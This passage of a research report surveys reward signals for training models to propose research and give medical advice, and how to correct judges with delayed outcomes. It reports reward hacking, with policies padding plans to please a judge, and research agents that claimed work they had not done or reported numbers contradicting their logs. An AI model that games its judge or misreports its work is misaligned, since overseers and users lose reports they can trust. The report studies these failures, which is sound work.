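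The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of it served as the judge. Only the judge saw the rubric and the summary of the solution. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the plan broke, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. The length penalty was added because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

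To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts reviewed each goal, spending up to 45 minutes each.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
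| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

All three experts preferred the trained model on 31 goals and the untrained one on two. This adds almost nothing to the 70% figure, because if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model, all three would prefer it on about 34 goals in 100 and the untrained one on about three. The experts therefore seem to have agreed that the trained model's plans were better on average, but not on which goals they were better for.

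The trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out, and the frozen copy that judged them during training helps explain why. Its scores for cost and effort kept improving, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a stronger check, got worse. The two judges' overall scores also diverged after about step 120, when the plans began to fill with unnecessary detail, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

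The gains held under stronger judges. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the trained models' plans on machine learning, medicine and recent preprints from eight subjects. Goel and colleagues reported relative improvements of 12% to 22% in one part of the paper and 10% to 15% in another. But the jury agreed only modestly with the experts (kappa 0.30) on the machine-learning goals, where the two could be compared. Claude was also not an independent juror, because it had helped to choose the rubrics and when to stop training.

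A model trained on medical goals improved more on the preprints than one trained on preprints did. That suggests the training taught general planning habits, such as checking for confounders, more than knowledge of any field. Goel and colleagues say the training may mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

### Citations as the reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on citations, which record what happened after a paper came out, instead of on a rubric that describes a good plan. From 2.1 million preprints, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, in which one paper had clearly more citations. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, and earns a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper. The citations took years to arrive, but the judge's choices can be checked against them exactly.

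The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right paper with the two shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

They then used the judge to train a second model, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes follow-up ideas. The judge compares each pair of ideas in a group, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, which takes 28 comparisons, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are, so it can't be used to tell whether the model is improving. Tong and colleagues measured improvement with a separate ensemble of judges, which preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's.

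Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that this judge learns from papers with unrelated aims, so it may pick up on a fashionable topic or an impressive-sounding result instead of the value of the idea. They had a model reduce each of about 100,000 computer science papers to a research goal and an idea, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five levels by average citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more.

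The reward model was trained on half the papers to predict the level from the goal and the idea. The model that generates ideas was trained on the other half, so that it could not earn rewards for ideas the reward model had memorised. The reward model predicted the right level for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one level for 90.6%.

In a separate evaluation, judges compared each generated idea with the one the original researchers pursued for the same goal. The share judged impactful was 30.7% for the untrained generator and 51.7% after reinforcement learning. Teaching the generator to copy published ideas, without reinforcement learning, lowered the share to 26.6%. Goel and colleagues also found that a small model's score fell, from 12.0% to 3.4%, when it learned to copy papers' solutions.

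### How the judges handle time

Pairing papers from the same year gives both about the same time to collect citations. Dividing citations by a paper's age is cruder. A paper from 2015 with 110 citations and one from 2023 with 30 both average about 10 a year, but citations tend to peak within a few years, so the older paper probably collected more in its early years.

A harder problem is that a model can learn about the future from its training data. Kale and colleagues' training and test papers cover the same years, 2010 to 2024, so a reward model can score a 2019 paper using what it learned about which topics became popular by 2023. Nobody has that knowledge when judging a new idea, so the 48.0% probably overstates the model's foresight.

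Tong and colleagues ran a better test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period their training pairs covered. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge did as well as before, at 83.1%. A judge built on an older model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, fell from 81.5% to 73.9%. The newer model's original training data may have included more about the topics of 2025, which would inflate its score. Papers from 2025 have also had little time to collect citations, so the test measures early attention.

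### Ideas nobody has tried

A judge that perfectly predicts the citations of next year's papers might still misjudge ideas that a model has just generated. The judge's training data contains only papers that somebody thought worth finishing and releasing. It has no examples of ideas that sounded promising and then failed, which are the ones an idea generator most needs to avoid.

The judge's comparisons are also harder when it assigns rewards than they were in its training. Tong and colleagues trained it on pairs with a clear gap in citations, but the ideas that compete for a reward all come from the same model and follow the same paper, so they probably differ little. The abstract of a finished paper also usually includes a result, and if the generator writes an abstract with a result nobody has obtained, the judge cannot detect this.

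Kale and colleagues remove the results and add the goal, which helps with the last problem. But they pair each goal with only one idea, so the reward model is never trained on two ideas for the same goal. It could get much of its accuracy from the goal alone, since some problems attract more citations than others. It would then give every idea for that goal the same reward, and the generator would learn nothing from it. None of these ideas has been carried out, so neither study shows how many would have earned their predicted citations.

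### Journal decisions as the signal

Gong and colleagues' test of management editors showed how hard it is to place a paper from its idea alone. They argue against using citations as a training signal, partly because citations don't exist yet when people decide which ideas to pursue. They instead trained judges on those people's decisions. They sorted journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers and trained models to predict an article's tier from the kind of short pitch the editors had judged.

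Each training example paired a pitch with its tier, and about 2,100 to 5,600 examples were enough for each field. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did worse. On articles published after June 2025, the best model for each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management it scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the editors' majority vote. The models were more accurate when they were more confident, so editors could rely on the confident judgments and read the other pitches themselves.

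It is less clear what the judges learned. Models of three different kinds found the same fields easy or hard, which Gong and colleagues take as evidence that the models were not just using surface cues. But they could all have learned the same surface cues from the data, such as which topics appear more often in the top psychology journals than in the lower ones.

The labels aren't fully independent of citations either, because the researchers checked their tiers partly against journals' citation figures in the seven fields other than management.

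The three sources differ most in how far anyone has tested the proposals that they produce.

| Source of reward | How well the judge did | Who compared the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from papers (Goel and colleagues) | A stronger jury agreed modestly with experts, kappa 0.30 | Experts, for machine learning only |
| Citations, in pairs (Tong and colleagues) | 82.7% of pairs, 83.1% on 2025 papers | An ensemble of judges |
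| Citations per year (Kale and colleagues) | 48.0% across five levels | Judges, by majority vote |
| Journal tier (Gong and colleagues) | 55.0% to 85.5% across four tiers | Nobody, since the study trained only judges |

### Proposals compared with what researchers did next

One way to test a model's research ideas without carrying them out is to check whether researchers later had similar ones. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents searched it and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the team compared with the papers published in those areas in 2026.

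Each proposal and paper was split into parts, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a model judged which parts matched. Rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, the average 2026 paper shared only 13.6% of its weighted parts with other papers from that year. This overlap among human papers is the human level, and across all areas the agents reached about 18% of it. They did slightly better on the papers they cited, at 26%. Their problems and motivations matched human papers far more often than their approaches and plans did.

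Part of the gap exists because people writing in 2026 could read each other's preprints and talk at conferences, while the agents' library stopped in 2025. But larger groups of agents and more background on each area did little to close the gap.

A proposal can also match no human paper because it is original, so Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper got the worst reviews, so they were probably weaker ideas rather than overlooked ones. None of the six models had the training that Goel, Tong or Kale and their colleagues used, so *IdeaTaste* shows what such training has to improve and could also be used to test a trained model.

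Matching the choice of a project's own researchers is a looser standard. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave eight models a project's results and two possible next steps, one from the project's authors and one from a similar paper. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' step regardless of order in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Always picking the step whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched the authors in 80%. Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose the authors' step 61% of the time. The models' low figures may mean that they choose badly, or that a project often has more than one reasonable next step.

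### Agents that carry out the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on the whole research process. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

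The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and reported that as a result. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unused.

The agents had also asked model reviewers for feedback in dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. Their criticism was right, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and the papers didn't improve. An accurate judge is therefore not enough if the model can't act on the criticism. Training on such reviews could still work, because it would change the model, whereas these agents only read the reviews.

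Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI would progress slowly at such work, are among the authors. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, ran a larger test with a model judge. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good one must meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, knowing the conditions in advance. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of them, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

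The judge could catch this because it read the agents' code and logs as well as the papers. Goel and colleagues' judge sees only a plan, which contains no results to check, but a judge that rewarded finished papers without checking the logs would encourage invented results. The pass mark is strict because one failed item fails the paper. If a check had 30 items and the judge wrongly failed each one 1% of the time, about a quarter of honest papers would fail. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent whose papers passed most often (11 of 15), which could reflect skill or a bias toward its own work.

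### Judges that prefer model-written papers

A judge may also favour a paper for how it is written. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the abstract or the introduction, from strong computer science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of similar length, and the same two models judged each replacement against the original. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each paper, the replacement scored higher every time.

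The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should include, much like the presence-based criteria that made medical answers longer and worse. A section that retold the whole paper met more criteria than one that left out material belonging in other sections.

To fix this, Li and colleagues learn new rubrics from the expert originals. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and another keeps revising the instructions until the originals outscore the model-written versions. On five papers kept out of this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the originals and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model-written sections. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy over coverage. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, learned new rubrics against the improved model, and trained it again.

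The method assumes that the expert's section is always better. Li and colleagues report no test in which people compared the originals with the models' versions, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the models' versions. Searching for differences between human and model writing can also turn up ones unrelated to quality, although the revising model had instructions to avoid them. The fix also worked unevenly. When GPT-5.6 judged with the second set of learned rubrics, it scored eight of ten models above the human authors.

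The reported score is the lowest of the scores from three sets of rubrics, on a scale where the human originals score 10. On paper sections, training raised the Qwen model from 8.1 to 9.6, ahead of every frontier model in the comparison. On sections of Wikipedia articles, training raised it only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to their training judge, which they say was too weak for that task.

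The human evidence for these gains consists of 38 judgments, all by the researchers themselves. Without knowing which model had written which text, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on continuations of stories. Margins that wide are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with the expert originals or a stronger model. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless announced that they had solved "AI slop", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). In a stronger test, outside experts would compare the trained model's sections with the originals without knowing which was which.

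## Correcting a judge as real outcomes arrive

Some of the answers a judge scores eventually lead to a known result, such as a patient phoning back or a paper collecting citations. These results usually come long after training and for only a small share of the answers. Statistical methods can use them to correct the judge's many earlier scores. The simplest method corrects only the average score, while more ambitious ones change a rubric's weights or the judge's score for each answer.

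### Correcting an average score

Suppose a judge estimates the chance that each answer's advice will turn out well, and its estimates average 0.80 over 10,000 answers. The developer knows the real outcomes for another 200 answers. The judge's estimates for those average 0.82, but only 70% turned out well, so the judge overrated them by 0.12 on average. Subtracting this error from 0.80 gives a corrected average of 0.68.

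Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. For an average, the formula is

corrected average = average score on the answers without outcomes − average of (score − outcome) on the answers with outcomes

The result is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, provided both sets are random samples of the same kind of answer. It is below 0.70 here because the 200 answers scored slightly higher than the rest and were probably slightly better answers.

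The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (score − outcome) ÷ 200 + variance of scores ÷ 10,000)

The second term is tiny, so the margin depends almost entirely on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. A judge that overrated every answer by exactly 0.12 would be easy to correct because its error would not vary. In the table, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the last column gives the number of outcomes needed for the same margin without a judge.

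| Method | Standard deviation of the error | Margin | Equivalent number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outcomes, no judge | – | ±0.064 | 200 |
| Judge that tracks outcomes closely | 0.25 | ±0.035 | 660 |
| Judge that tracks them weakly | 0.45 | ±0.063 | 206 |
| Judge unrelated to outcomes | 0.52 | ±0.073 | 153 |

A judge that tracks outcomes closely more than triples the value of the 200 outcomes, while a useless one makes the estimate worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss with a number, λ, that sets how far to trust the judge:

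corrected average = average outcome − λ × (average score with outcomes − average score without)

In the example, the estimate is 0.70 − λ × 0.02. With λ = 1 it is 0.68 again, and with λ = 0 the judge's scores have no effect. The method picks λ from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same formula to combine automatic scores with human ratings and notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased even when the scores are biased.

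A developer can use corrected averages to judge whether one policy does better than another, if each policy has its own sample of outcomes. The correction doesn't help with training, because subtracting the same amount, such as 0.12, from every score leaves the differences between answers unchanged.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, learn how a judge's scores relate to real outcomes for different kinds of case. For example, answers that score 0.8 might turn out well 80% of the time for most patients but only 60% of the time for patients who take several medicines. Their method gives more precise estimates when the judge lacks some relevant fact or was trained on a different population. But a correction that depends only on the patient still shifts all sixteen answers to that patient's question together. To change what the policy learns, the correction has to depend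 on something that differs between the answers, such as their length.

### Combining several early signals

Developers can also look for better early evidence than a judge's score. For the woman of sixty with raised blood pressure, they might find out whether she filled her prescription and came to her follow-up visit. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine such signals into one prediction of the outcome. Technology companies have adopted the method since a first version of the paper circulated in 2019.

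The method needs older records of both the early signals and the eventual outcome, and a new experiment measuring how a treatment changes the signals. A regression on the older records estimates how strongly each signal predicts the outcome. Suppose filling the prescription predicts a 10-percentage-point higher chance of controlled blood pressure a year later, and attending the follow-up predicts a 20-point higher chance. If a new policy raises the share of patients filling prescriptions by 6 points and the share attending by 2, its predicted effect on the share with controlled blood pressure is 0.10 × 6 + 0.20 × 2 = 1 point.

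Three assumptions make this prediction valid:

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and untreated patients are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the outcome only through the signals, which is Prentice's fourth condition.
- Comparability: the same signals predict the same outcome in the old records and in the new experiment.

Surrogacy is more plausible with several signals than with one. Clicks on honest advertisements may predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement can attract clicks without creating any interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reveal much of the difference between the two kinds of advertisement.

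Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, using nine years of results. They treated the programme in Riverside as the new experiment and learned the link between early signals and long-term employment from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

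| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early gains faded, so extending them would have overstated the programme's effect for years. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, even though one of its assumptions failed a direct test. People in Riverside had employment 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference that is small but unlikely to be chance. The result is encouraging, but a single programme can't show how often the index would work when that assumption fails.

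*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test at Netflix. It compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days for 1,098 versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, by the researchers' count. That figure looks slightly too high, because the predictions showed no clear effect in 86.5% of cases and the full results in 79%, so the two must have differed in at least 7.5%. Always concluding "no clear effect" would have agreed with the full results 79% of the time.

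The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% were clear winners after 63 days, and it would have launched 65% of all the winners. It never recommended a version that proved clearly harmful. But this was an easy case, because the early signal was the same outcome measured sooner, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners expect early values of an outcome to predict poorly when the outcome is a rare event, such as a travel booking, or when the product is new or has changed radically. The same problem may apply to strokes, which are also rare.

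### Fitting rubric weights to outcomes

A rubric score is also a weighted sum, so a developer could set its weights with the same kind of regression. Each answer gets a 1 or 0 for each criterion, the regression estimates how much each criterion predicts the outcome, and the estimates replace the physician's weights. In the chest-tightness rubric, asking about current medicines might deserve more than 3 points.

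The closest published methods fit rubric weights to judgements rather than real outcomes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare criteria in pairs and choose the more important one. The resulting weights picked the preferred answer up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights, but the researchers warn that the model may misjudge which criteria matter in healthcare. *Autorubric* (2026) uses regression to estimate how many points each criterion was worth in teaching assistants' marks. The fit was almost perfect for three of four exam questions (R² of at least 0.985), but the fourth reached only 0.542, mainly because assistants had marked some answers as a whole or adjusted totals by hand. The fit to patient outcomes would be far worse than that, since they depend on much more than the answer.

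Cao and colleagues offer some evidence that fitted weights help. They selected six attributes of answers, then either wrote them into the judge's rubric or used fitted weights to combine the judge's ratings of them. With the same labels, the weighted ratings matched the reference choices more often, by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points.

Netflix researchers have fitted weights to measured effects, though for business metrics instead of rubrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how they used past experiments to build a weighted combination of short-term metrics. They found it better than the existing metric on 123 past tests and have since calculated it for 257 tests.

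Regression on outcomes can give the wrong weights when something else affects both the criterion and the outcome. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) explain this problem for clinical endpoints in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. In the chest-pain case, a policy might ask about medicines mostly when the patient seems seriously ill. Those patients do worse, so the regression could give the question a negative weight, and training would teach the policy to stop asking.

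The method chooses weights for the early signals so that, for each type of patient, a treatment's effect on the weighted score matches its effect on the outcome. It first predicts outcomes from the patient's characteristics and early signals. It then simulates each patient's signals with and without the treatment, and picks the weights that make the effects on the score and the outcome agree best. In simulations and one real experiment, the resulting scores predicted effects better than established methods did. But the method requires that researchers have measured whatever makes some patients sicker than others, and that the treatment affects the outcome only through the signals.

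Outcomes are also too scarce to fit the weights in most rubrics. If meeting a criterion raises the chance of a good result from 70% to 73%, the usual formula for trials implies that detecting the difference would take about 3,500 patients whose answers met the criterion and 3,500 whose answers didn't. Most HealthBench criteria belong to a single conversation, so developers couldn't fit the weights of those criteria this way. It might be possible for criteria that recur across many questions, such as the 29 in *Health-SCORE*.

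### Recalibrating the judge during training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor correct the score for each answer and use the corrected scores in training. Their judge gives a probability that an answer is correct. They adjust it with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers:

new odds = 0.57 × (old odds)^1.04

The correction changes a probability of 0.90 to 0.85, and 0.50 to 0.36. The labels mark whether answers to mathematics problems, written by four models other than the policy, are right or wrong. The researchers did not have to wait for these labels, and they kept the correction's two numbers fixed throughout training.

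The correction held up fairly well as the policy changed. On 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the calibration error (the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the share of answers that were right) was 0.074. A second judge, built on the same model and calibrated with the same labels, took its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions and had an error of 0.141. The policy trained with the better-calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher, which could be chance. In 57% of the groups, the policy's eight answers were either all right or all wrong, which limited what the policy could learn from either judge.

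This kind of recalibration also can't change the order of answers, because a higher old probability always gives a higher new one. If the judge scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, it will still do so afterwards. But recalibration can change how strongly training favours one answer over another, because Agnihotri and Kapoor's version of GRPO depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

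The fit on mathematics worked poorly on computer code. Only 74% of the code answers that the judge originally rated above 0.9 were right, probably because a model that reads a program without running it misses some failures. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The researchers also suggest relabelling about 100 hard mathematics problems to correct the judge's overconfidence there, but have not tried it. A developer could use medical outcomes instead of these labels, but would need more than a hundred, because an outcome gives much less information about an answer than a right-or-wrong label does.

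No published system seems to keep retraining its judge as delayed outcomes arrive, though a company could do this without reporting it. Tong, Kale and their colleagues came close by training judges on citations, but they trained them only once, on papers that were already years old. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model without a judge. The model forecasts a real event using only information available at the time, and is rewarded once the result is known. This works for forecasts because the prediction doesn't affect the event, whereas medical advice can change what happens to the patient.

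### Advice that nobody followed

A developer learns how advice turned out only if someone received it, acted on it and reported back. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 60% of patients follow the advice, and the judge overrates the answers by 0.05 for these patients and by 0.20 for the rest, who perhaps found the advice confusing. The average error across all patients is 0.11. A developer with outcomes only from those who followed the advice would measure an error of 0.05, and correcting by that amount would leave the scores 0.06 too high on average.

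One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely report back. If the developer hears from 80% of patients with mild symptoms and 20% of those with severe ones, each reported mild case counts 1.25 times and each reported severe case 5 times. This works if the patients who report back are typical of others with similar symptoms, which would not be true if, say, severe patients who recover were more likely to report back than those who don't. Ji and colleagues assume a simpler situation, in which every case has the same known chance of having its outcome recorded.

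Developers can create that situation by choosing patients at random for follow-up and making every effort to reach them. Complete follow-up of a few hundred patients may be more useful than partial follow-up of thousands. In the first Penda study, about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call, and 96% of those who answered felt better. Without assumptions about the rest, the share of all patients who felt better could be anywhere from 38% to 98%.

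Because some patients ignore advice, developers can compare everyone who received one version of it with everyone who received another, whether or not they followed it. Advice that is correct but too confusing to follow then rightly counts as worse. Developers can also choose at random which of several acceptable answers a patient sees, to get outcomes for answers the judge ranked lower. They can't do this with answers that look dangerous, so any good advice that the judge wrongly considers harmful will stay untested.

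### A policy that has moved on

Corrections also go out of date as training changes the policy's answers. In the earlier example, the judge's average was 0.80, its error 0.12 and the true average 0.68. Suppose that after more training the judge's average rises to 0.90, but its error grows to 0.25 because the policy has learned to exploit it. The true average is now 0.65. A developer who still subtracts 0.12 gets 0.78 and concludes that the true average rose by 0.10, when it actually fell by 0.03.

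The same danger affects the surrogate index. Athey and colleagues show that a failure of comparability does little harm when a treatment barely changes the early signals, but can do a lot of harm when it changes them strongly. If comparability is not assumed, the first six quarters of the Riverside data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. Rubric training is meant to change the score as much as possible, so the assumption matters most there.

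Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their method can handle some shifts of this kind. The usual approach is to give more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones. But suppose 5% of the old answers were very long and 50% of the new ones are. Among 200 old answers with outcomes, the 10 long ones would carry half the weight, so the estimate would be very uncertain. Reweighting couldn't help if none of the old answers resembled the new ones.

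The more reliable remedy is to collect outcomes for the current policy's answers. Random audits of releases provide these outcomes after deployment, and limiting how much the policy can change between audits keeps the last correction usable for longer. Both work best when outcomes arrive within weeks.

### Outcomes that arrive after the model is gone

If developers replace a model every six months, a five-year outcome arrives ten models later. It can still be useful if the developer has kept the answer and the patient's details. The developer can have a new judge score old answers and check whether the scores predict what happened. Each outcome is tied to an answer, so it can test every later judge, although it is less informative about later policies that write very different answers.

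Some links between early signals and outcomes also still hold when a model is replaced. Lower blood pressure reduces the risk of a stroke whichever model recommended the treatment. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices, listing the smallest set of early signals that has matched long-term outcomes in several studies. If six quarters of employment data were enough for many job-training programmes, researchers could estimate the effect of a new one without waiting nine years. A developer could use a similar index for medical advice, correcting the judge against patients' blood pressure after a few months while the model is still in use.

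Such an index captures only effects that pass through the signals it contains. If a new model recommended daily aspirin more often, some patients would have serious bleeding, and an index built on blood pressure would not reflect that harm.
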